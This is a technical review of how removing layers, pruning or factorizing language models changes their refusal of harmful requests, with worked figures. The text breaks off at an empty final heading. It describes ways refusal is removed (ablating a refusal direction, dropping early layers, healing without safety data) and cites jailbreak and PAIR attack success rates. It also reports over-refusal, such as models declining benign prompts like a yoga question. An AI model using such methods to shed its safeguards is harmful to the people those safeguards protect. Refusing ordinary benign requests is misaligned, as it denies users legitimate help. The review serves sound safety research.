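# Refusal behavior after layer dropping, structured pruning and low-rank factorization of language models

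## What do these compression methods remove, and how is refusal measured afterwards?

Compression methods shrink a trained large language model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. A model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at the common precision of 16 bits. Some methods delete parts of the model, and others replace its large matrices with approximations that take fewer numbers to store. People who compress a model normally test the result on capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about knowledge, reading or reasoning.

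Developers also train chat models to refuse requests for help with, say, a weapon or a fraud, and scores on exam-style questions don't measure this behaviour. Finding out how compression affects refusal requires knowing which parts of the network each method removes, and having a way to count refusals that still works when the compressed model has trouble writing a sentence.

### Inside a transformer layer

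Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

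x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attn stands for attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own slice of the attention matrices. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a larger set of intermediate values, called channels, applies a non-linear function to them, and projects the result back to the original width. Llama-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each layer has 32 heads and 11,008 MLP channels, and holds about 3% of the model's parameters.

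Each layer adds its contribution to a running total, so the final vector equals the initial one plus the contributions of all the layers. For this reason, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, expected that layers with small contributions could be removed. But each layer computes its contribution from the total so far, so removing one changes the input of every later layer. They therefore expected removing an early layer to do more harm than removing a late one.

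### What each method deletes

Depth pruning, or layer dropping, deletes whole layers, including all their heads and channels, and feeds the output of the last layer before the gap into the first layer after it. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a layer also removes its share of the computation per token and of the key-value cache (the memory that stores attention data about earlier tokens), and that the pruned model needs no special software.

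Width pruning keeps every layer but makes each one narrower. Removing an MLP channel means deleting the matrix row that computes it and the matching column in the matrix that uses it. Removing an attention head means deleting its slice of each attention matrix. LLM-Pruner, a baseline in *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), uses gradients to estimate how much the model's error would change without each group of weights that must be removed together, and selects groups to prune from those estimates. SliceGPT, another baseline in that paper, narrows the residual stream by running a principal component analysis on the hidden vectors and shrinking every weight matrix to fit the reduced width.

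Depth and width pruning are both structured, meaning they remove complete units and leave smaller, dense matrices. Unstructured pruning sets scattered individual weights to zero while the matrices keep their shape, and quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Neither is a subject of this report, though some of the evidence on refusal comes from unstructured pruning and needs to be labeled as such.

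Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, without deleting any units. It usually uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The method keeps the r strongest patterns, where r is the rank, and drops the rest. An n by m matrix holds nm numbers, and the two thin matrices (n by r and r by m) together hold r(n + m), so factorization saves space only when r is smaller than nm/(n + m). For a square matrix, this limit is half its width. The figures below are for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 4,096 singular values.

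| Rank r | Singular values kept | Numbers stored | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 50% | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| 1,638 | 40% | 13,418,496 | 80% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 8,388,608 | 50% |
| 512 | 12.5% | 4,194,304 | 25% |

Discarding the first 2,048 patterns therefore saves nothing, and a 20% saving requires discarding three patterns in five. The damage depends on how weak the discarded patterns are, so newer methods such as *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) weight the patterns by the activations that sample text produces. Factorization keeps every layer, head and channel, but each now computes an approximation of what it computed before.

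Many pipelines end with healing, a short fine-tuning run that lets the remaining parameters adjust. Gromov and colleagues heal on ordinary web text, while Dhoka and colleagues include harmful and benign prompts with answers written by the unpruned model. A refusal rate measured after healing reflects the fine-tuning as well as the deletion, so it isn't directly comparable to one measured before.

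### How a method finds what is redundant

Most pruning methods run the model on a sample of text, the calibration data, and compute a score for each unit. For whole layers the best-known score is Block Influence (BI), which Men and colleagues introduced. Let x be a token's vector as it enters a layer and y the same token's vector as it leaves. Then

BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where the average runs over all tokens and texts in the sample. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. A layer that hardly turns the vector gets a BI near zero. Men and colleagues rank the layers by BI and delete from the bottom, and they report that models of 7 and 13 billion parameters can lose about a quarter of their parameters this way at a small cost on most benchmarks.

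Gromov and colleagues use a close relative, the angular distance

d = (1/π) arccos [ (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) ].

Here x is the vector entering a run of n consecutive layers, and y is the vector leaving it. The angular method computes the distance between them for the last token only, because no other token's vector depends on the whole text, and deletes the run with the smallest average distance. A cosine of 0.95 gives a BI of 0.05 and an angular distance of 0.10. BI scores each layer separately, so the layers removed may be scattered, whereas the angular method always removes one contiguous run.

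Both teams computed their scores on general text. Men and colleagues used PG19, a collection of books, and tested base models, which have had no safety training. Gromov and colleagues used C4, a large crawl of web pages. Neither formula uses the model's written answer, and such text contains few requests that a chat model would decline. Refusal therefore doesn't affect the score, and a layer that only supported refusal would rank as dispensable.

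Gromov and colleagues allow layers to be scored on a sample from the task the user cares about. Dhoka and colleagues computed Block Influence (BI) on 126 healing examples, 21 from each of six pools, including a safety pool that mixed harmful and benign prompts. But the score measured only how much a layer changed the direction of the vectors on those prompts, not whether the model would still refuse without that layer. BI remains a standard measure. For example, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) ranks layers by it and then measures the damage on FineWeb-Edu, another body of web text.

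*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to smaller units, scoring individual attention heads by how strongly they attend to the marker at the very start of the text. Strong attention to this marker suggests that a head does little else. High-scoring heads were mostly safe to remove as judged by accuracy, which, like the earlier tests, measures capability.

### How a model learns to refuse

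In pre-training, a language model learns to continue text from an enormous corpus, which gives it nearly all its knowledge and fluency. Developers then fine-tune it into a chat model on example conversations, including some in which the assistant declines. Many also use preference optimization, which makes the better of two candidate answers more likely. Refusal comes almost entirely from this second, much shorter stage. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a paper on models that run on edge devices, infers from refusal's small share of training that pruning will remove it as noise. This is plausible but needs to be measured, because even brief fine-tuning can change how the model uses parts it needs anyway.

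One way to look for refusal inside a model is to compute its refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector r. They did this for every layer and for several token positions after the instruction, then chose the best vector using separate validation prompts. To remove this direction from the residual stream, they replaced every vector x with x − r̂(r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The models then answered many harmful requests. When the researchers instead added r to the stream during harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

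Describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over a missing ability. Steering a model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. A single direction is useful for measuring refusal in a compressed model, though part of the mechanism may lie outside it.

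A layer with a low Block Influence score could still matter for refusal. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. Suppose a layer adds a vector that is perpendicular to its input and one fifth as long. The cosine similarity is then 1/√1.04, or about 0.98, so the Block Influence is only about 0.02. If the added vector lay along the refusal direction, the layer would have a large effect on whether the model refuses, despite its low score. This example is hypothetical, and real layers may not behave this way.

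### How researchers count refusals

The basic measure is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. The simplest way to identify refusals is phrase matching. Dhoka and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one of 27 stock phrases. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, send a compressed model harmful prompts and count an attack as successful when the reply lacks typical refusal phrases. The resulting attack success rate (ASR) is one minus the refusal rate. The "attack" may be a plain request with no trick in it.

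Phrase matching detects refusals fairly well in fluent models. In a study by Dhoka and colleagues, one author labelled 240 replies from unpruned, pruned and healed models without seeing the phrase-matching rule's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on 92% of the replies. The rule found 88% of the replies that the human marked as refusals, so it slightly undercounts them. An earlier version missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama-3.2 uses.

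Phrase matching can also misclassify incoherent replies from a damaged model. If someone asks a heavily pruned model how to forge a prescription, it might reply, "The paper is of the doctor, doctor the, 1. form 1. form the the of." The reply contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching records compliance and the ASR goes up, even though the reply is useless for forging a prescription. Incoherent text that contains a refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry the the sorry form", would count as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues note that phrase matching does not check whether a reply is coherent or harmful, and they add a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

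Such judge models read the whole reply, but their instructions differ in how they treat incoherent text. The judge in *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents under social-engineering attacks, counts only explicit refusals, so a confused reply is not a refusal. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the judge rates whether the model answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and a non-answer gets 0, the same as a complete refusal. The garbled reply about the prescription would therefore lower the refusal rate under the first rule and raise it under the second. The StrongREJECT rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, handles this case better because it scores whether the model refused and also how convincing and how specific the reply was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Nonsense can then count as a non-refusal and still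 get the lowest scores for content.

A judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks can also, in effect, detect any reply that is not a refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge that reported successful jailbreaks on 61% to 70% of ordinary benign prompts, which contained no attack. On harmful prompts, the success rate it reported was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate.

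*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts incoherent replies separately. The study applied unstructured pruning to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a vision-language model, and a judge sorted the model's replies to harmful inputs into genuine refusals, coherent harmful answers and failures. The original model refused 39% of the time, complied 61% of the time and never failed. With half of its weights set to zero, it refused 22% of the time, complied 56.1% and failed 22%. Counting every failure as compliance would put the attack success rate (ASR) at 78.1%, a rise of 17 points, even though the share of coherent harmful answers fell by 5 points. Phrase matching would give an ASR between 56.1% and 78.1%, depending on how many of the failed replies contained an apology. The experiment did not test layer dropping or factorization, but the same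 ambiguity affects any study of heavy compression that reports a single ASR.

Measuring refusal of harmful prompts is also not enough, since a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. Evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the share of benign requests that a model declines. A common test is XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with superficially similar benign ones. Dhoka and colleagues use 100 of each and average the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts with the compliance rate on the benign ones. A model that refuses everything still scores 0.5 on this measure, as does a model that produces only incoherent text when refusals are detected by phrase matching.

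Comparing refusal with capability requires correcting both for chance. Retention is the compressed model's score divided by the original's. A model whose balanced score drops from 0.80 to 0.50, the chance level, has a retention of 0.63 even though it can no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Chance-corrected retention subtracts the chance level from both scores before dividing, which gives zero in this case. Multiple-choice tests with four options need the same correction, with a chance level of 0.25.

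### The two claims

The literature on compression and safety contains two claims. The first, which is much weaker than the second, is that models refuse fewer harmful requests after compression. To support it, a study has to show that coherent answers, not garbled ones, replaced the refusals. It should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), to distinguish a general increase in compliance from a lost ability to recognize harm.

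The second claim is that refusal falls more than capability does. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that pruning breaks up the parts of the network responsible for safety but leaves the ability to write coherent text intact. If so, passing a benchmark check before release would not show that a model still refuses harmful requests. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about structured pruning in general, arguing that redundant computation can hide the loss of a specific component from accuracy tests.

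The second claim is harder to test because the result depends heavily on which capability is compared with refusal. Dhoka and colleagues score MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by the probability the model gives to each answer letter, so a model can do well on it without being able to write a sentence, whereas a refusal has to be written out. If compression damages writing in general, refusal will seem to suffer more than knowledge even when the damage isn't specific to safety. A fair test compares refusal with other tasks that require written output, such as solving a mathematics problem or following a formatting instruction, on the same compressed model.

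Ablation studies provide only indirect evidence about the second claim. In these studies, researchers switch off a component they suspect of supporting refusal, which can show that a model needs a certain head or layer to refuse. But a compression method chooses what to remove using a score such as Block Influence, and ablation studies don't show whether that score would ever select the same head or layer.

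## Does a model refuse less after whole layers are removed?

In the most direct test, Dhoka and colleagues deleted layers from four small chat models and measured refusal and five other abilities, before and after healing. All four models refused fewer unsafe prompts after the layers were removed, but several of the other abilities fell much further, so the result gives little support to the idea that layer removal damages safety first. Two other studies cover lighter cuts and a model with 8 billion parameters.

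### The test on four small models

The four models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-2-1B, which have between 1.2 and 1.7 billion parameters. The team ranked each model's layers by Block Influence and removed the lowest-ranked 12.5% to 25%, depending on the model. In a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B, that range is two to four layers.

They tracked six capabilities. Three require text in an exact form: structured output (text in a fixed format such as JSON), function calling (a correctly written request to an outside tool) and instruction following. They measured math with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and knowledge with MMLU. For safety, they used the balanced XSTest score, which averages the refusal rate on 100 unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on 100 benign ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python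 process.

The human check of the phrase-matching rule covered 240 replies, 30 for each combination of model family and prompt type. Of the replies the rule marked as refusals, 94% were also refusals by human judgment. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only some of the replies came from pruned models, so these figures don't show how well the rule works on those models, whose replies are probably the hardest to classify.

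### How far refusal fell

The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the new answers were harmful, which they list as a limitation. The pruned models had also lost most of their ability to do tasks that need careful writing, keeping at most 5% of their original score on function calling and at most 7% on math. Some of the lost refusals may therefore have been replaced by unusable text.

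On the safety score itself the damage looks much milder, since the pruned models kept between 75% and 85% of it. Most of that apparent resilience comes from the score's floor of 0.5, which leaves little room to fall. Chance-corrected retention removes the floor:

corrected retention = (pruned score − floor) / (unpruned score − floor)

OLMo-2-1B scored 0.85 on safety before pruning and retained 85% of that score, so its pruned score was 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Subtracting the floor of 0.5 from both scores leaves 0.2225 out of an original 0.35, or 64%. OLMo did the best of the four models, but it still lost about a third of its ability to treat unsafe and benign prompts differently, compared with the 15% loss implied by the uncorrected figure. Function calling and math don't need this correction because a model that guesses scores about zero on them.

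The table sets safety beside knowledge, which has a floor of 0.25, and beside instruction following, which has none.

| Model | Safety, unpruned score | Safety kept | Safety kept, corrected | MMLU, unpruned score | MMLU kept | MMLU kept, corrected | Instruction following kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
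| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

After correction for guessing, Llama, Qwen and OLMo retained more of their safety than of their knowledge, while SmolLM2 retained less. The first three results count against the idea that layer removal generally harms refusal more than knowledge, but those for Llama and OLMo are weak evidence because both models had little measurable knowledge to lose on MMLU. Before pruning, Llama scored 0.32, only 0.07 above guessing, and OLMo scored 0.36. An error of 0.05 in Llama's pruned score would change its corrected retention by about 0.7. Of the three, only Qwen had a solid MMLU score before pruning.

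SmolLM2 is the exception. It kept 87% of its MMLU score while its safety score fell most of the way to its floor, so a deployer who tested it only on MMLU would have missed the drop in safety. These numbers are also noisy, because with 100 prompts of each kind, sampling error can move a balanced score by about 0.06 in either direction. SmolLM2 started only 0.24 above the floor, so the correction increases that error to about 0.27. The gap between 0.29 and 0.68 could therefore be much smaller than it looks.

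Instruction following is a better comparison than MMLU because, like refusal, it requires written output. Corrected safety retention is well above instruction-following retention on Qwen but within 0.04 of it on Llama, SmolLM2 and OLMo, so on those three models refusal fell about as far as the general ability to do what a prompt asks. This would be expected if removing layers had damaged the model's writing as a whole, including its refusals, but four models are too few to establish that.

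Dhoka and colleagues also measured how closely the four models agreed on the order in which the six capabilities broke down. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.92 on the raw retention scores and 0.62 after correcting for chance. Part of the apparent agreement, and part of safety's apparent robustness, came from the high chance-level scores on the safety and MMLU tests.

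The pruned OLMo model refused at most 51% of unsafe prompts, so its balanced score of 0.72 implies that it answered more than nine in ten benign prompts. It therefore still refused mostly unsafe prompts. The pruned SmolLM2 model had a balanced score of about 0.57, so its refusals depended much less on what the prompt asked for.

### What healing brings back

After pruning, Dhoka and colleagues healed each model on a mixture of six pools of examples, one per capability, with target answers written by the unpruned model. The standard run used 1 million tokens. They compared several ways of dividing these tokens among the pools. One gave every pool an equal share, another gave more to the capabilities that pruning had damaged most, and a third, which they call a planner, set the shares using 21 short trial runs.

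The effect on refusal of how the healing tokens are divided is clearest in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The unpruned model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of benign ones. Healing with equal shares, which included safety examples, reproduced this over-refusal. The planner assigned no tokens to the safety pool, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe and 6% of benign prompts. In the table, the rates marked "about" are calculated from the published scores and over-refusal rates, and the unsafe range for the pruned model covers all four families.

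| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Pruned, not healed | 29% to 51% | about 12% to 34% | 0.58 |
| Healed with equal shares, 1M tokens | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Healed with equal shares, 4.48M tokens | about 98% | 52% | 0.73 |
| Healed with shares set by damage, 1M tokens | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 |
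| Healed by the planner, no safety examples | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

The planner's model failed to refuse half of the unsafe prompts, compared with 3% for the original, yet by the balanced score it had recovered 99% of its original safety. The score averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, which fell by 47 points, with the compliance rate on benign prompts, which rose by 45, so the two changes nearly cancel. Looking only at over-refusal would be equally misleading, because it fell from 51% to 6%, which looks like a plain improvement. Dhoka and colleagues therefore advise reporting both rates, and note that the better trade-off depends on where the model will run.

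The difference between the refusal rates on unsafe and benign prompts is 46 points for the unpruned Qwen, about 17 for the pruned model, and 44 for the planner's model in the last row. Healing restored nearly all of this difference without any safety examples. The pruned model apparently still contained what it needed to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and training on other tasks was enough to make it usable again. Healing didn't restore the original readiness to refuse. The unpruned Qwen had refused too readily, so the finding may not carry over to a model with a better starting balance.

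SmolLM2 changed in the same direction, refusing 75% of unsafe and 21% of benign prompts after healing with equal shares, but 43% and 8% with a variant of the planner. On Llama, the planner cut refusal of benign prompts from 16% to 9%, and the published scores imply that refusal of unsafe prompts fell from about 89% to about 65%. The planner also limited training to Llama's last three layers, while the equal-shares run trained small add-on matrices in every layer, so the two runs differed in more than their data. OLMo's refusal rates hardly changed under any of the divisions of the data.

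When the healing mixture included safety examples, refusal was among the quickest abilities to recover. After 1 million tokens, split equally among the healing pools, the four models had 96% to 104% of their original balanced safety score but only 15% to 38% of their math score. Extending the run to 4.48 million tokens raised math to between 29% and 58% and barely changed safety. These figures probably overstate the recovery, because the healing pools closely resembled the tests (the math pool was the training half of GSM8K). They still suggest that a developer who heals a pruned model can restore its refusals with little training if the healing data includes examples of refusal.

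Dhoka and colleagues tested only four small models, pruned each using a single criterion at one main depth of cut, and used only English prompts. They leave open whether larger models or other pruning criteria would give the same results.

### What happens after a lighter cut

Removing a quarter of the layers is a large cut for a small model, and comparing refusal with capability is more informative when both still work. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in a side experiment in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. They mainly study models that run the same block of weights several times, but they also removed layers from ordinary models to test whether their results came from that design or simply from doing less computation.

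They used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and identified refusals with a judge model combined with a check for common refusal openings. Their "refusal gap" is how much more often a model declines harmful prompts than harmless ones, the same difference computed for Qwen above. The share of this gap that remains after compression equals the chance-corrected retention of a balanced score with a floor of 0.5. The two studies' results can therefore be compared on the same scale, though they used different prompts and counted refusals differently.

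Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers. With two of them removed, it kept 89% of its refusal gap and 63% of its GSM8K accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference between these two shares is 0.08 to 0.47, so sampling error alone doesn't explain why refusal held up better than math. Refusal also held up better on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the four models in the study by Dhoka and colleagues. Removing a single layer there left refusal ahead of math by 0.30, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.57. Both intervals are wide, partly because math was tested on only 120 problems. But the order was the same under the heavier cuts in the other study, where corrected safety retention was between 0.29 and 0.64 and math was close to zero.

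Larger cuts to Qwen3-1.7B produced broken text. Azizi and colleagues discard a reply before scoring it if more than a quarter of its three-word sequences repeat earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice. With three quarters of the layers left, only 57 of the 260 replies to harmful prompts and 18 of the 200 replies to harmless ones passed. Among the replies that passed, the refusal rate was 97% on harmful prompts, up from 80%, and 56% on harmless prompts, up from 5%. GSM8K accuracy was below 1%.

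Refusal rates rose here but fell in the four-model study. The counting method may explain part of the difference, since a judge model may count a useless reply as a refusal when phrase matching would count it as compliance. At half depth and below, the judge marked more than 93% of replies to both kinds of prompt as refusals, yet Azizi and colleagues describe the most heavily cut model as neither refusing nor helping. Their second measurement, which generates no text, supports this description. It is the log probability that the model assigns to a sentence that begins to comply with a harmful request. This dropped from −2.8 in the full model to −13.2 with a quarter of the layers left, so the model had become very unlikely to write even the opening of a harmful answer.

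In the models that reuse one block of weights, refusal weakened before math ability did. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally runs its block four times. At two passes it kept 89% of its GSM8K accuracy and 78% of its refusal gap, while the share of harmful prompts on which it gave real help rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Nearly all of these replies were coherent. At a single pass, the gap had shrunk proportionally more than math accuracy in all three models with both measurements, but only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was the difference larger than sampling error could explain. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state could still tell harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly after one pass. Running fewer passes isn't pruning, since it deletes no weights, but the results show that a language model can stay fluent and competent at math while its refusal weakens, and that the order found in ordinary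 models doesn't hold for all language models.

### A model with 8 billion parameters

Refusal measurements on larger models with layers removed are rare. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) covers pruned models of around 7 billion parameters, and Chhabra and Khalili measure refusal in pruned Llama models, but in both, the pruning zeroes out weights inside layers and removes no layers. Li and Harris (2026) do report refusal measurements in *SafeDepth*, where two depth-pruned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct serve as baselines for a method of skipping layers safely. Each has 24 of the original 32 layers. One was made with ShortGPT, the Block Influence method of Men and colleagues, and the other with LaCo, which merges layers.

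WildGuard, a judge model, labelled the replies. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests, and the human jailbreaks are HarmBench requests placed inside prompts that people wrote to get around refusals. The last column shows FlexiDepth, which skips layers without deleting them.

| Measure | Full model | ShortGPT | LaCo | FlexiDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, HarmBench | 3.8% | 70.4% | 20.8% | 12.0% |
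| Unsafe replies, StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 73.2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe replies, human jailbreaks | 9.0% | 87.0% | 62.9% | 55.4% |
| Benign XSTest prompts refused | 4.4% | 76.8% | 46.4% | 12.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 70.4% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 65.7% |
| MMLU accuracy | 67.0% | 30.3% | 33.9% | 65.5% |

The scores in the first row probably reflect broken replies that the judge sorted more or less arbitrarily. With eight layers removed, the ShortGPT model was scored as giving unsafe replies to 70% of the HarmBench requests, against under 4% for the original, but also as refusing 77% of benign prompts. It is less likely that removing the layers produced a model that helps with most harmful requests and refuses most harmless ones.

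The other results support the same conclusion. On WildJailbreak, another set of adversarial requests, 98% of the ShortGPT model's replies and 89% of the LaCo model's got stuck in a loop, and the ShortGPT replies averaged 1,014 tokens under a limit of 1,024. A looping reply can still contain a correct answer. DiffSkip, another layer-skipping method in the comparison, looped on 95% of GSM8K problems but got 63% of them right, presumably because it answered before it started repeating itself. The two pruned models, however, solved about 2% of those problems and scored zero on a harder math test and two coding tests.

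The one measurement at this size doesn't settle whether depth pruning makes a large model comply with harmful requests. It does show that removing a quarter of the layers was too much for this model without further repair. Chance-corrected MMLU retention was 0.13 for ShortGPT and 0.21 for LaCo, whereas Men and colleagues had reported small losses from cuts of about this size on the base models they tested. Anyone who ran a standard benchmark on these versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have rejected them before considering safety. The study doesn't include a larger model with a lighter cut, or one healed after a heavy cut, which would matter more for deployment.

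### Skipping layers instead of deleting them

FlexiDepth keeps the model intact and trains a small network, a router, to decide which of the last 16 layers to run for each token. This saves computation but not memory, so it isn't compression in the usual sense, but it is still informative because the model continues to work. Li and Harris found that FlexiDepth kept 93% of its GSM8K accuracy and nearly all of its MMLU score, and that only 4% of its WildJailbreak replies looped. But the share of unsafe replies to human jailbreaks rose from 9% to 55%.

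These numbers fit the claim that safety can fall much more than capability, and garbled text can't explain them. But the model still refused openly harmful requests, with an unsafe rate below 2% on the plain requests in StrongREJECT. On benign WildJailbreak prompts, which resemble jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, the refusal rate fell from 22% to 5%, so some of the change was a greater willingness to comply with elaborately worded prompts of any kind. Refusals of benign XSTest prompts, however, rose from 4% to 12%.

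Safety and math accuracy diverged more sharply with Router-Tuning, a similar method that Li and Harris tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the version that skips whole layers, unsafe replies to HarmBench requests rose from 4% to 81%, while GSM8K accuracy went from 71% to 72%. Only 2% of its WildJailbreak replies looped. MMLU accuracy fell from 74% to 56%, so a broad knowledge test would have given some warning.

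It's unclear how much of this comes from the missing layers. Both methods involve training, which can weaken refusal by itself. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, rose by almost 6 points under Router-Tuning and almost 4 under FlexiDepth. Skipping layers is unlikely to cause such gains, so these models probably differ from their originals in more than the layers they run. A fair test would give the same model the same training with every layer switched on.

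The amount of computation doesn't determine the result by itself either. When Li and Harris switched single skipped layers back on, the unsafe rate fell for some layers and rose for others, which raises the question of whether particular layers are responsible for refusal. Their method, SafeDepth, trains a router in two phases while the original weights stay frozen. After the first phase, which trains the router only to produce good text with little computation, the model gave unsafe replies to 47% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8% for the full model. The second phase rewards routes that lead to safe and useful answers. It reduced the unsafe rate to 30% and lowered GSM8K accuracy by about one point.

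## Are the layers that look redundant the ones that support refusal?

When pruning removes a quarter of the network or less, the layers it selects overlap little with those that researchers have linked to refusal. Pruning mostly removes layers near the end, while studies of refusal mostly point to layers before the middle. If depth pruning harms refusal more than accuracy, this small overlap is evidence against the simple explanation that the layers with the lowest importance scores are the ones a model uses to refuse. Layer numbers below start at 0, so the last layer of a 32-layer model is layer 31.

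### Which layers pruning removes

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, ranging from 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, followed a similar pattern. Healing on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text allowed only slightly more layers to be removed before the drop.

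Removing layers damaged the models even while MMLU accuracy stayed flat. Gromov and colleagues also measured the pruned models' next-token prediction error on ordinary web text. After healing, the error rose slowly and steadily with the share of layers removed, and it didn't jump where MMLU collapsed. On Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag also began to fall with the first layers removed. The team suggests that the early layers hold much of the knowledge and the deep ones do more of the reasoning, but they didn't test refusal.

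Their angular distances also show where the dispensable layers are. Deep layers resemble their neighbours most, except for the final layer, which changes its input more than almost any other. This led to a rule that needs no measurement, which is to keep the final layer and delete backwards from the one before it. To cut a quarter of a 32-layer model, the rule removes layers 23 to 30. Models pruned this way did badly at first, but after healing they nearly matched those pruned by angular distance. However, the pattern of similarity varied between models. The Qwen models also had similar layers near the start, and the last few layers of Phi-2 seemed to matter.

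### What happens when researchers remove early layers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, looked for the layers a chat model needs to refuse. They removed runs of consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and counted how often each layer was missing when a model answered a harmful prompt. The layers with the highest counts were mostly early, such as layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B, and almost none were late. Removing the high-count layers raised the attack success rate in all four models on 100 harmful prompts, with GPT-4 judging the replies.

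This ablation study has trouble separating refusal from comprehension. Zhao and colleagues note that some early layers are also crucial for understanding the prompt, and that some replies from the shortened models were neither standard refusals nor harmful answers. A model might fail to refuse a request for a weapon because it no longer recognizes what the user wants. The analysis also doesn't compare the lost refusals with losses in other abilities. Gromov and colleagues expect removing an early layer to disturb everything after it, so losing refusal when an early layer is removed isn't evidence that the layer has a special safety function.

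In a second experiment in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues retrained single layers of Mistral-7B to produce safe replies instead of deleting them. They then attacked the model with PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 12% after they retrained layer 4, 19% after layer 13 and 78% after layer 26. Early and middle layers appear to be better places to add refusal than late ones, at least with this technique, but they may not be the layers that produced the model's existing refusals.

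### Where harmful and normal requests diverge

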